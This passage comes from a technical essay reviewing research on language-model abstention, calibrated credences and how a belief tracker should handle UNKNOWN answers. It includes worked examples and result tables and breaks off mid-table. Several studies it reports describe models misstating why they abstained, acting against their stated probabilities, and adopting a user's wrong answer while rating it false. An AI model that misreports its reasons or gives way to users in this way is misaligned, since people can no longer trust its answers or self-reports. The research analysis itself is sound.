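A prompt can lead a model to answer UNKNOWN even when the premises determine the answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 problems from FOLIO and 500 from FLD, a set of artificial logic problems that need up to 20 steps. The premises determined the answer to every problem, with half true and half false. The models first chose between True and False, then answered the same problems with Unknown as a third option.

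| Problems and model | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, three options | Answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

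On average, the models answered Unknown to 34.5 per cent of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects, adding Unknown lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Changes to the option's label made little difference:

- Replacing True, False and Unknown with the letters A, B and C changed the Unknown rate by at most 6.3 points.
- "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" gave much the same rates as "Unknown".
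- The unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points.
- Moving the option to first or second place changed it by at most 4.1 points.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers the abstention, whatever it says, and that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. But the result with random words has a simpler explanation. Given a choice of True, False and Cerulean, a reader would probably guess that Cerulean means "neither", and one model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The experiment shows that models can work out what the third option is for, but it doesn't show that they choose it without being uncertain.

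The fall in accuracy isn't strong evidence either. Someone who can't solve a true/false problem will still guess right half the time, so honest abstention lowers accuracy too. A better test is what happens when the models have to answer the problems they had abstained on. They were right 66 per cent of the time. If a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin, and k is the share it knows, then

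k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32.

On this assumption, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had called Unknown. The estimate ranges from 5 to 67 per cent across models and problem sets. A model that slightly favoured the right answer on every problem could also get 66 per cent right without reliably solving any of them, so the pooled figure isn't the strict lower bound that Ling and colleagues take it to be.

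The models also abstained more often on harder problems. With only two options, they were right on about 79 per cent of all problems. The figures imply that they were right on about 86 per cent of the problems they later answered, but only 66 per cent of those they later called Unknown. Longer proofs also led to more abstention. All these Unknown answers are unwarranted as claims about the premises, but many are reasonable signs that the model was struggling.

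The three models are small, inexpensive versions, and size seems to matter. In the Gemma 4 family, training to follow instructions raised the Unknown rate in the two smallest models but barely changed it in the two largest, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters.

### How much evidence is one UNKNOWN?

Ling and colleagues also tested 600 underdetermined problems, and the models answered Unknown to 85.1 per cent of them, compared with 34.5 per cent of settled problems. An Unknown answer is therefore some evidence that the premises leave the question undetermined.

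How much depends on how many questions are underdetermined to begin with. Let r be that share, u the rate at which the model answers UNKNOWN to underdetermined questions, and v the rate for questions that the premises settle. The share of UNKNOWNs that are warranted is

ru / (ru + (1 − r)v).

The numerator counts the warranted UNKNOWNs, and the denominator counts all of them. With the measured values of u and v, the formula gives:

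| Model and method | u | v | Warranted if r = 10% | if r = 33% | if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question | 81% | 73% | 11% | 36% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, procedure | 70% | 53% | 13% | 39% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 88% | 41% | 19% | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2, procedure | 88% | 36% | 21% | 55% | 71% |
| Ling and colleagues' three models | 85% | 35% | 22% | 55% | 71% |

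In the first row, the share of warranted UNKNOWNs is hardly above r, so Claude's UNKNOWN under that strict prompt gave almost no evidence that a question was undetermined. If the file settles nine questions in ten, most UNKNOWNs in every row are mistakes. A model that looks reliable on a benchmark with many underdetermined questions may therefore do much worse on a firm's well-documented files.

### Can the model report why it abstained?

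Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had answered Unknown to the settled problems because they were incapable of solving them or because the problems were objectively unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" 94.6 to 100 per cent of the time, which was always wrong because the problems were settled.

Ling and colleagues describe this as models denying that they can answer. But Unknown officially means that the premises don't settle the matter, so a model that missed a step without detecting the mistake would naturally give that as its reason. Under either interpretation, a tracker that used this question would log nearly every unwarranted UNKNOWN as warranted.

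The written reasoning was not much more helpful. According to a small classifier, 40.6 per cent of the reasoning behind the abstentions supported the correct label, 37.4 per cent supported the opposite one, and the rest supported neither. The first two shares are too close to show that the models usually reached the correct answer and then abstained anyway, as Ling and colleagues concede in their appendix.

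For a question about the world, one has to find out whether the model knows the fact. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods for this:

- use the probability that the model assigns to its answer
- ask it for a confidence score
- train a classifier on its internal states
- add "none of the above" to the options
- ask whether it needs more information
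- ask it to judge its own answer

Small changes to the prompt altered the verdicts. With the "none of the above" method and Mistral-7B, inserting extra spaces left the decision to accept or reject unchanged on 93 per cent of questions. But the method accepts nearly everything, and of the questions it rejected in at least one version, it rejected only 25 per cent in both. A standard score for abstention barely changed under such edits, because it measures how many rejections are right overall rather than whether the same questions are rejected each time.

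Different methods also disagreed, and in the worst cases two methods gave the same verdict on only 7 per cent of the questions. Agreement that low means one method rejects almost everything the other accepts, so badly chosen cut-offs are a likely cause. Zhao and colleagues found automatically selected cut-offs as extreme as 0.01 and 0.98. The models are also old, and most are small, although the 70-billion-parameter model wasn't reliably more stable than the smaller ones. Even so, we can't use a second method of this kind on its own to overrule a doubtful UNKNOWN, since its own verdict may depend on a few spaces.

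### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for the decision to abstain before the model writes anything. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the model's score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference correctly predicted whether the full reply would answer or abstain in 97.6 per cent of cases.

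Researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. One set, for example, included questions that needed several documents, one of which was missing. To find the components that affect whether a model answers or abstains, they gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to favour answering the answerable questions and abstaining on the others. They then applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted made up about 5 per cent of the total in the median model.

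Components that favour answering tended to act earlier, while those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening either group moderately produced a trade-off:

| Change | Answerable questions with an abstention | Unanswerable questions with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen components for answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
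| Strengthen components for abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues got a better result by training a small classifier on the contributions of these components. The classifier reduced the abstention rate on answerable questions to 12.7 per cent and made the decision whether to answer more accurate by 12.2 points. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, as seems likely from the figures, the share of unanswerable questions that were answered also fell, to roughly 25 per cent. So the models contained information about which abstentions were unwarranted, but didn't fully use it when deciding whether to answer.

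The two opposing groups of components are not strictly opposed. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components for answering, 31.7 per cent of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent switched the other way. These components seem to help separate answerable from unanswerable questions rather than simply push towards an answer. The classifier also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which a tracker usually doesn't have when it uses a commercial model through an online service.

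### Statements that are neither true nor false

A third answer may also mean that a statement has no truth value. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave models the options "true", "false" and "neither true nor false". Their "neither" statements concern things that don't exist, some from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others invented ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

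The negation test is unreliable for statements about things that do not exist. There is no city called Norminsk, so one reader may call "Norminsk is not in Jamoates" true and another may decline to. A model that answers UNKNOWN to "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and YES to its negation may have followed the first reading without making a mistake.

Dies and colleagues were mainly interested in whether these statements disturb a model's other judgements. They put 100 of them in the prompt and asked about a real fact, such as the location of Surat. Across the 21 models tested, many of the facts that a model had previously called true lost that label:

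| Subject | Called true before, no longer after invented statements | After fictional statements |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 59% | 43% |
| Medical treatments | 66% | 60% |
| Word definitions | 53% | 45% |

These figures count changes to "false" and changes to "neither" together, so they don't show how many new abstentions there were. The main results also lack a comparison with 100 unrelated true statements in the prompt, so part of the effect may come from the long list itself.

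In a parallel test, Dies and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise true statements from the models' internal states, then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. After retraining, it no longer recognised about 2 per cent of the city facts and 47 per cent of the word definitions it had previously recognised as true. For familiar facts, the models' internal distinction between true statements and others may be much steadier than their answers. But retraining a classifier is a different kind of change from adding text to a prompt, so the rates from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

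A tracker should therefore avoid filling its prompts with unrelated material, and should suspect an UNKNOWN that appears only after the prompt has changed.

### What to do with a doubtful UNKNOWN

If the premises have a translation into logic, the tracker should run the solver and skip the other checks. If they don't, it can start with the negation test, which asks the model the opposite question. A definite answer to that question is a good reason to recheck the "unknown", but not to trust the definite answer straight away.

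Repeating the same prompt is a weak check. When Ling and colleagues asked three more times about problems that had received an unwarranted Unknown, the models repeated that answer all three times in 66 per cent of cases. Rephrasing the question is better, and the two yes/no questions about entailment are a good choice because they still allow a warranted UNKNOWN, whereas a forced choice between true and false would turn it into a guess.

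The new wording should also say what counts as "follows". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) separates formally valid inferences from those that people accept in everyday reasoning. It lets models answer "undetermined" partly because the right judgement can depend on assumptions about the context. A model might answer UNKNOWN to W because shipments that leave on Monday sometimes get delayed. That answer is sensible in a warehouse but wrong if the rule in the file has no exceptions.

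Finally, the tracker should log a reason that someone can check, such as the missing premise that Huang and colleagues request in step 2. "The question is unanswerable" gives the reader nothing to check. If the logged reason is that W depends on whether the shipment left on Monday, the reader can see that the file already contains this fact. This won't expose every mistake, because the model might name something that the file leaves open but that W doesn't depend on, such as whether the customer signed for the parcel.

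If these checks produce a definite answer, the tracker can record it, but should mark it as provisional and withdraw it first if a contradiction appears. This caution is needed because about a third of Claude's newly resolved answers were wrong, and a false commitment can make a later correct answer look wrong. If the checks disagree, the tracker should keep the UNKNOWN, add no literal, and store the paired answers and the stated reason beside it.

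## How does a three-way answer compare with a calibrated probability?

A model could state a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, instead of choosing between YES, NO and UNKNOWN. A credence shows how strongly the model leans towards an answer, which a label can't. But a set of credences needs different checks from a set of literals, and the numbers are only useful if they are related to how often the model is right and what it does.

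### What calibration requires

A model is calibrated if its stated credences match how often the statements turn out to be true. Suppose a model judges 100 statements:

| Credence | Statements | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |

This model is perfectly calibrated on these statements. If only 35 of the first 50 had been true, the share in that row would have been 0.70, 0.20 below the stated credence. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of statements in each row. In that case it would be half of 0.20, or 0.10.

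A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell true statements from false ones. Of the 100 statements, 67 are true, so a model that gave every statement a credence of 0.67 would be perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a model that always answers UNKNOWN is always consistent.

### From a number to a label

The usual way to turn a credence into a three-way answer is to choose a threshold t above 0.5:

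- YES if the credence is at least t.
- NO if the credence is at most 1 − t.
- UNKNOWN otherwise.

With t = 0.85, the 50 statements in the first row get a YES and the other 50 get an UNKNOWN. If the model is calibrated, at least 85 per cent of its YES answers will be true on average. The best value of t depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

Converting a credence to YES, NO or UNKNOWN discards most of its information. Credences of 0.86 and 0.99 both become YES, while 0.16 and 0.84 both become UNKNOWN, although 0.16 is close to the cutoff for NO and 0.84 is close to the cutoff for YES. Applying a different threshold later requires the original credences, which can't be recovered from the labels.

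The conversion also suits questions about the world better than questions about given premises. Suppose the invoice file contains the two rules and the fact M, and the model has information from elsewhere that customers had paid for 95 per cent of Monday shipments. A credence of 0.95 in P is reasonable, and the conversion gives YES. But the premises entail neither P nor not-P, so the correct answer is UNKNOWN. The model would need to give three credences instead: that the premises entail P, that they entail not-P, and that they entail neither. A model that interpreted the file correctly would give the third a credence close to 1, and so would answer UNKNOWN with high confidence.

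### Ten tickets

Calibrated credences can produce contradictory literals. In a fair lottery with ten tickets and one winner, "this ticket loses" has a credence of 0.9 for each ticket. These credences are perfectly calibrated, since nine of the ten statements are true whichever ticket wins. But with t = 0.85, the model answers YES to all ten, and the tracker records that every ticket loses, which contradicts the premise that one wins.

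The repair that Salla and colleagues use doesn't help much here. The first nine answers cause no contradiction, so the tracker keeps them and changes the tenth to UNKNOWN. The record is now satisfiable, but it entails that ticket 10 wins, which the model thinks is only 10 per cent likely. If the tracker asks the questions in another order, the record entails a different winner. (A weighted MaxSAT solver would also have to pick a winner arbitrarily, because all ten answers have the same strength.)

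A high enough threshold prevents such conflicts. Take k statements that cannot all be true, with credences p(1) to p(k):

1. In every possible situation, at least one of the statements is false.
2. The probabilities of their negations must therefore add up to at least 1, so (1 − p(1)) + … + (1 − p(k)) ≥ 1.
3. Rearranging gives p(1) + … + p(k) ≤ k − 1, so the average credence is at most 1 − 1/k.
4. At least one of the credences is no higher than the average, so it is at most 1 − 1/k.

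If t is above 1 − 1/k, at least one of the k statements therefore falls short of a YES.

| Statements in the conflict (k) | Threshold must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The same bound covers NO answers, since a NO to a statement is a YES to its negation. With t = 0.85, a conflict involves at least seven literals. No threshold below 1 excludes every conflict, because a large enough lottery can always produce one. Raising the threshold also leaves more questions unanswered.

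The bound assumes that the premises are certain and the credences are coherent, meaning that a single assignment of probabilities to the possible situations produces all of them. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. For example, a model could give 0.9 to exactly ten statements, including a statement and its negation, and still be calibrated if the other eight are all true.

A satisfiable record doesn't guarantee coherence either. In the invoice file with only the two rules, M is true whenever P is, so the credence in P should never exceed the credence in M. A model that gives P a credence of 0.8 and M a credence of 0.6 is therefore incoherent. But with t = 0.85 both become UNKNOWN, and the tracker has nothing to check. A tracker that stored the credences could find the mistake by checking whether any assignment of probabilities to the file's four possible situations matches both credences.

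### Is belief just high credence?

Many philosophers have found it natural to say that believing something is having a credence in it above some threshold, a view known as the Lockean thesis. The lottery is the standard problem for this view. Henry Kyburg, who introduced it in 1961, showed that three plausible principles don't fit together:

- It is rational to believe a statement if its credence is high enough, even if it falls short of 1.
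- Anyone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B can also rationally believe "A and B".
- It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

Kyburg gave up the second principle, so on his view one may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. In 1965, David Makinson described a similar case, in which an author has good reasons for every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains some mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet giving up any one of them would seem to make her less reasonable.

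A belief tracker relies on the second principle, because it tests all the commitments together. If we accept Kyburg's view, an unsatisfiable record of threshold answers doesn't necessarily mean the model has made a mistake. But people usually keep a record so that they can draw conclusions from several entries at once, and this gets riskier as they combine more entries. If ten independent statements each have a credence of 0.9, the chance that all of them are true is only 35 per cent.

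Other philosophers keep the second principle and restrict the first. Hannes Leitgeb, for example, lets the threshold depend on the context so that the resulting beliefs stay consistent. On his account, a person considering all ten tickets has no belief about whether any particular ticket loses. His approach seems the better model for a tracker, and the bound gives a rough way to apply it. For a set of five questions, a threshold above 0.8 keeps the beliefs consistent if the credences are coherent.

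### Balanced evidence and no evidence

Someone with a credence of 0.5 may have a lot of evidence that points equally in both directions, or no evidence at all. New evidence should usually move the credence further in the second case.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for surprising patterns in scientific data. The system proposes a hypothesis, runs an analysis to test it, and measures how much the result changes a language model's belief. To estimate the belief, it asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the count. The share of "true" answers is the credence. The system represents the belief as a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of the credence. The distribution becomes narrower as the total count grows, which represents a more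 firmly held belief.

In the original version, fifteen answers of "true" and fifteen of "false" could have come from either kind of uncertainty. A revision in February 2026 replaced the two answers with five, from "definitely false" through "uncertain" to "definitely true", and added the option "cannot comment". An "uncertain" counts as half a "true" and half a "false". If we assume that a "cannot comment" adds nothing to either count, the two cases come apart:

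| Case | 30 replies | Credence | Standard deviation | Credence after new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced evidence | all "uncertain" | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| No evidence | all "cannot comment" | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The last column assumes that the model sees a new result and then answers "definitely true" 24 times and "definitely false" 6 times. The "cannot comment" option thus works like the no-literal rule, except that the missing replies still affect the width of the distribution. Agarwal and colleagues don't report measuring how well the option works. Its success depends on the model choosing "cannot comment" for the right reason, and the models that Ling and colleagues tested were poor at explaining their own abstentions.

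Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether a model combines old and new evidence without help. GPT-4o started with a credence of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its credence fell to 0.51, as if the earlier credence had no effect. Adding the new replies to the old count gave 0.74, which they consider a proper Bayesian update, but this seems doubtful. If the facts on each side are equally strong, they favour neither answer, and Bayes' rule would leave the credence at 0.96. The formula gives a lower number because it treats 30 replies from the same model as 30 new observations.

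### Sets of probabilities

A range of probabilities can also represent a lack of evidence. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five versions of a model on the same data with different settings. Each version adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the same frozen model. An answer's lower probability is the lowest that any version gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The system commits to an answer if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that no other answer beats in this way.

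For a yes/no question, this rule is simpler than it looks. The upper probability of NO is 1 minus the lower probability of YES. So YES wins if its lower probability is above 0.5, which means that all five versions favour YES. Here are three invented cases:

| Probability of YES in the five versions | Average | Range | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 | YES or NO |
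| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | YES or NO |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.6 to 0.9 | YES |

The range distinguishes the first case from the second, but the output doesn't, so a tracker would need to store the range as well. The rule doesn't avoid the lottery problem either. In a lottery with three tickets, all five versions could correctly give each ticket a two-thirds probability of losing, and the system would then commit to "this ticket loses" for all three.

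Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time and was right in 89 to 98 per cent of those cases. For questions with free-text answers, the system first groups answers that mean the same thing. It also adds the probability of any answers it hasn't written out to each answer's upper probability, which makes it more cautious.

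The researchers compared the method with the unmodified model and with the same five adapters averaged into one prediction. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The first three columns give the accuracy when each method answers only the 80 per cent of questions it is most confident about. The last two show how well a confidence score detects inputs in which the researchers had replaced the supporting text or the question. In those two columns, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the figures for averaging use the better of two scores.

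| Question set | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, averaged | Accuracy, range | Detection, averaged | Detection, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 79.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% | 0.854 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 71.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.723 | 0.882 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 73.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| OpenBookQA | 97.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 0.767 | 0.781 |
| ARC-Challenge | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 0.742 | 0.783 |

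Nearly all of this model's gain in accuracy comes from training the adapters, since averaging them works about as well as keeping the range. The range is more useful for detecting bad inputs, but the difference is large only on TriviaQA with a passage, and on Qwen2.5-7B an averaged score did better. Using the midpoint of the range as the credence also gives better calibration on CoQA, with an error of 0.045, compared with 0.080 for the average and 0.156 for the unmodified model.

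The system also abstained when it should. On CoQA, where the questions are about a passage, Gemma committed to an answer 47.6 per cent of the time with the right passage and only 3.6 per cent of the time with a wrong one. On the multiple-choice set OpenBookQA, replacing the supporting fact lowered the commitment rate much less, from 87–92 per cent to 65–71 per cent across the three models. But the remaining answers were still accurate, so the models probably hadn't needed the fact for those questions.

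Manchingal and colleagues stress that the rule has no threshold to tune. But the number of adapters has a similar effect, because adding another version can widen the range and never narrow it. The rule also counts a refusal as a commitment when all the versions agree on it, whereas a tracker would have to treat it as an abstention. Gemma committed to a reply for 97.2 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 38.4 per cent of harmless ones, because all five versions agreed on refusing the harmful ones.

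### When an abstention is evidence

Under the no-literal rule, an UNKNOWN leaves the belief state as it was. A probabilistic tracker can learn something from it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a proposition W after the model answers UNKNOWN are

odds before × (chance of UNKNOWN if W is true) / (chance of UNKNOWN if W is false).

If the two chances are equal, the odds stay the same and ignoring the answer loses no information. Otherwise, the UNKNOWN is evidence for or against W.

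In one test in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model plays 20 Questions, trying to identify a secret object by asking an examiner yes/no questions. The examiner, also a language model, can answer "yes" or "no", or "pass" if the question is ambiguous or only partly true of the object.

Suppose the remaining candidates are an eagle, a chicken, a dolphin and a shark, all equally likely, and the model's question is "Can it fly?". The examiner would probably say yes for the eagle, no for the dolphin and the shark, and pass for the chicken, which can flutter but not fly far. If the chance of a pass is 80 per cent for the chicken and 5 per cent for each of the others, a pass raises the probability of the chicken from 25 to 84 per cent, but a tracker that did not record the pass would leave it at 25 per cent.

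In the experiment, most models' questions became harder to answer with yes or no as the game went on and the remaining candidates became more alike. Several stronger models still did well, and the researchers suggest that they used the passes as partial evidence. This is plausible, but the same result could occur if those models got more information from their other questions.

A pass from an examiner who knows the object is also better evidence than an UNKNOWN from a model that may not know the answer. In Mohammad and Hasan's tests, Phi-2 abstained about equally often whether a conclusion followed from the premises or was ruled out by them, so its UNKNOWN was practically no evidence for either side.

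An abstention may be more informative about the model's earlier answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B short factual questions, repeated each question once, and then offered it the option to abstain. It abstained on 94 per cent of the questions it had got wrong both times, but also on 62 per cent of those it had got right both times. If right and wrong answers were equally common, an abstention would raise the probability that the earlier answer was wrong from 50 to 60 per cent. Not abstaining would be much stronger evidence, lowering that probability to 14 per cent.

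Updates like these need measured abstention rates, which vary a lot with the model and the prompt. The no-literal rule needs none.

### Do models have credences to report?

A model will produce a number if asked for one, but it isn't obvious that the number describes a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether rules of coherence apply to language models. They distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it.

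Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if it is defective when false. Believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is defective if you aren't, but merely imagining it is not. They think it is too quick to conclude that language models have beliefs because they seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing involves believing. We could learn this fact from a model that doesn't know it, just as we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow.

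This standard counts against models trained only to predict text, because their internal states serve their function if they lead to good predictions, whether or not they represent the world correctly. If most people who write about a myth repeat it as fact, a high probability for the myth is a good prediction. But developers usually train models further on human ratings, and if the raters reward true answers, representing the world correctly can become part of the internal states' function. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence rules apply to only some language models. For these models, they propose deriving credences from next-token probabilities.

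One could object that raters can only reward what *seems* true to them, so the standard for a model's internal states would be approval rather than truth. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a child also learns to speak truthfully from fallible adults, and we don't conclude that the child has no beliefs. The comparison is imperfect, since a child can also check claims by looking, but it suggests that the raters' fallibility alone doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs.

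A researcher who only wants to use the numbers can settle for checking whether they are consistent with one another and predict what the model does.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models update their credences by Bayes' rule. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and derived its credence that the patient had diabetes from the probabilities of the answers "T" and "F". They then revealed the remaining measurements and derived the credence again. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. These estimates and the first credence determine what the second credence should be. For example, if the first credence is 0.3 and the new measurements are three times as likely with diabetes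 as without it, the second should be 0.56.

The average squared difference between the actual and the calculated second credence was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. An average of 0.06 means a typical gap of about 24 percentage points, and 0.25 means a gap of 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated credence predicted the diagnosis better than the one the model gave, so the direct answers seem to be less reliable than the models' estimates for the new measurements. For those six models, even the first credence predicted the diagnosis better than the second, although it was based on less information.

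### Do they guide decisions?

Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They asked each model for a credence, then showed it the market's probability and invited it to bet. A model with a credence of 0.6 in an event should bet against it if the market's probability is 0.7, because by the model's estimate the market's figure is too high. The models bet on the side that matched their credence at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

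Each model mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the goal it was supposed to maximise, so the bets weren't random. One explanation is that the models changed their credences when they saw the market's probability. The prompt told them to bet in line with their own beliefs, but the researchers had asked for those beliefs before showing them that probability. This can't be the full explanation, because a model that completely trusted the market would have no reason to bet. In one of the two versions of the test, betting nothing would have come closer to the ideal bets than most models' bets did.

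*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* takes a more careful approach. In it, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then apply two tests that work without knowing what the model is trying to achieve:

- Once we know the stated probability, the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient has the condition.
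- As the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient has the condition.

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients but recommends treatment for only half of them. If the condition turns out to be more common in the treated half, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that no agent in a broad class of nearly rational decision-makers could act this way if the stated probabilities were its true beliefs. Finding no such difference between the two halves proves little, because a model that states random numbers and takes random actions would also show none.

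In simplified diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine, the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, but only a little for the strongest models. Rounding may account for some of the missing information. If a model outputs 0.3 for any probability between 0.25 and 0.35, its decisions can still depend on the exact value. A three-way answer is far coarser than a rounded probability, so we should expect it to leave out much more of what drives a model's decisions.

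### Which number should a tracker use?

There are several ways to get a credence from a model, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Pal and colleagues measured whether models defend their answers more firmly when they are more confident. A score of +1 means greater confidence always goes with more persistence, and −1 means it always goes with less. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, the score was −0.89 when they took confidence from the model's output probabilities, but +0.64 when they took it from how often the model repeated an answer across samples.

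Tran compared four measures on the same conversations. After a model had answered a question, the user asked again, agreed, or objected, sometimes while suggesting a right or wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the measures behaved as follows:

| Measure | Change after the user's follow-up |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same |
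| Probability of the answer's wording | often rose in the same turns |
| Classifier on internal states | rose for answers that stayed wrong and for answers that became right |
| Probability of "true" when asked about its own answer | hardly moved, except after a wrong suggestion |

A single follow-up lowered the calibration error of the first measure, raised that of the second, and left that of the fourth unchanged. The fourth measure itself fell by 0.85 on average when the user persuaded the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. If the question was about the new answer, the model was repeating the user's claim while rating it as probably false.

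The classifier result held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four of the other models, and the fall in stated confidence was mostly specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Still, the choice of measure can change the record. If the stated confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while the probability of the wording rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a tracker with t = 0.85 would change YES to UNKNOWN by the first measure and UNKNOWN to YES by the second. A tracker that uses credences should therefore take them all from the same measure, ask each question in a fresh conversation, and check the calibration on questions similar to the ones it will record.

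## How does it compare with abstention in question answering?

Question-answering benchmarks mark each answer against a key, and many let the model abstain. These measure how well a model chooses when to abstain, but not whether its answers are consistent with each other, which is what a belief tracker checks.

### From smudged characters to unanswerable questions

Abstention is older than language models. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject an input instead of classifying it. Engineers call this the reject option. The best rule is to reject an input whenever its most likely class has a probability below some threshold. A higher threshold means fewer errors and more rejections.

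In 2018, the reading test SQuAD 2.0 introduced another reason to abstain. It added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but whose answers aren't in the accompanying passage. Abstaining is the only correct response to these questions, just as UNKNOWN is the only correct answer to an underdetermined one. Chow's machine, by contrast, rejects an input because it can't determine which class is correct, although one of them is.

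Selective prediction is the modern form of Chow's idea. A system produces an answer and a confidence score, and it withholds the answer if the score is too low. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied this to deep neural networks in 2017 and measured two quantities: coverage, and risk, which is the error rate among the answers given. Suppose we rank a model's 100 answers by confidence:

| Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
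|---|---|---|---|
| top 20 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| top 50 | 6 | 50% | 12% |
| all 100 | 30 | 100% | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every cutoff gives the risk–coverage curve. A better method has a lower curve.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example of why models should be compared at equal coverage. One model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while another answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. The second might also reach 99 per cent if it gave only its most confident answers.

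### When does abstaining pay?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with credence p in its best answer should compare two options:

1. Abstaining earns 0.
2. Answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average.
3. Multiplying the second expression by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

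So answering pays if p is greater than t, and abstaining pays if it is smaller. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score for answering is 4p − 3:

| Credence in the best answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
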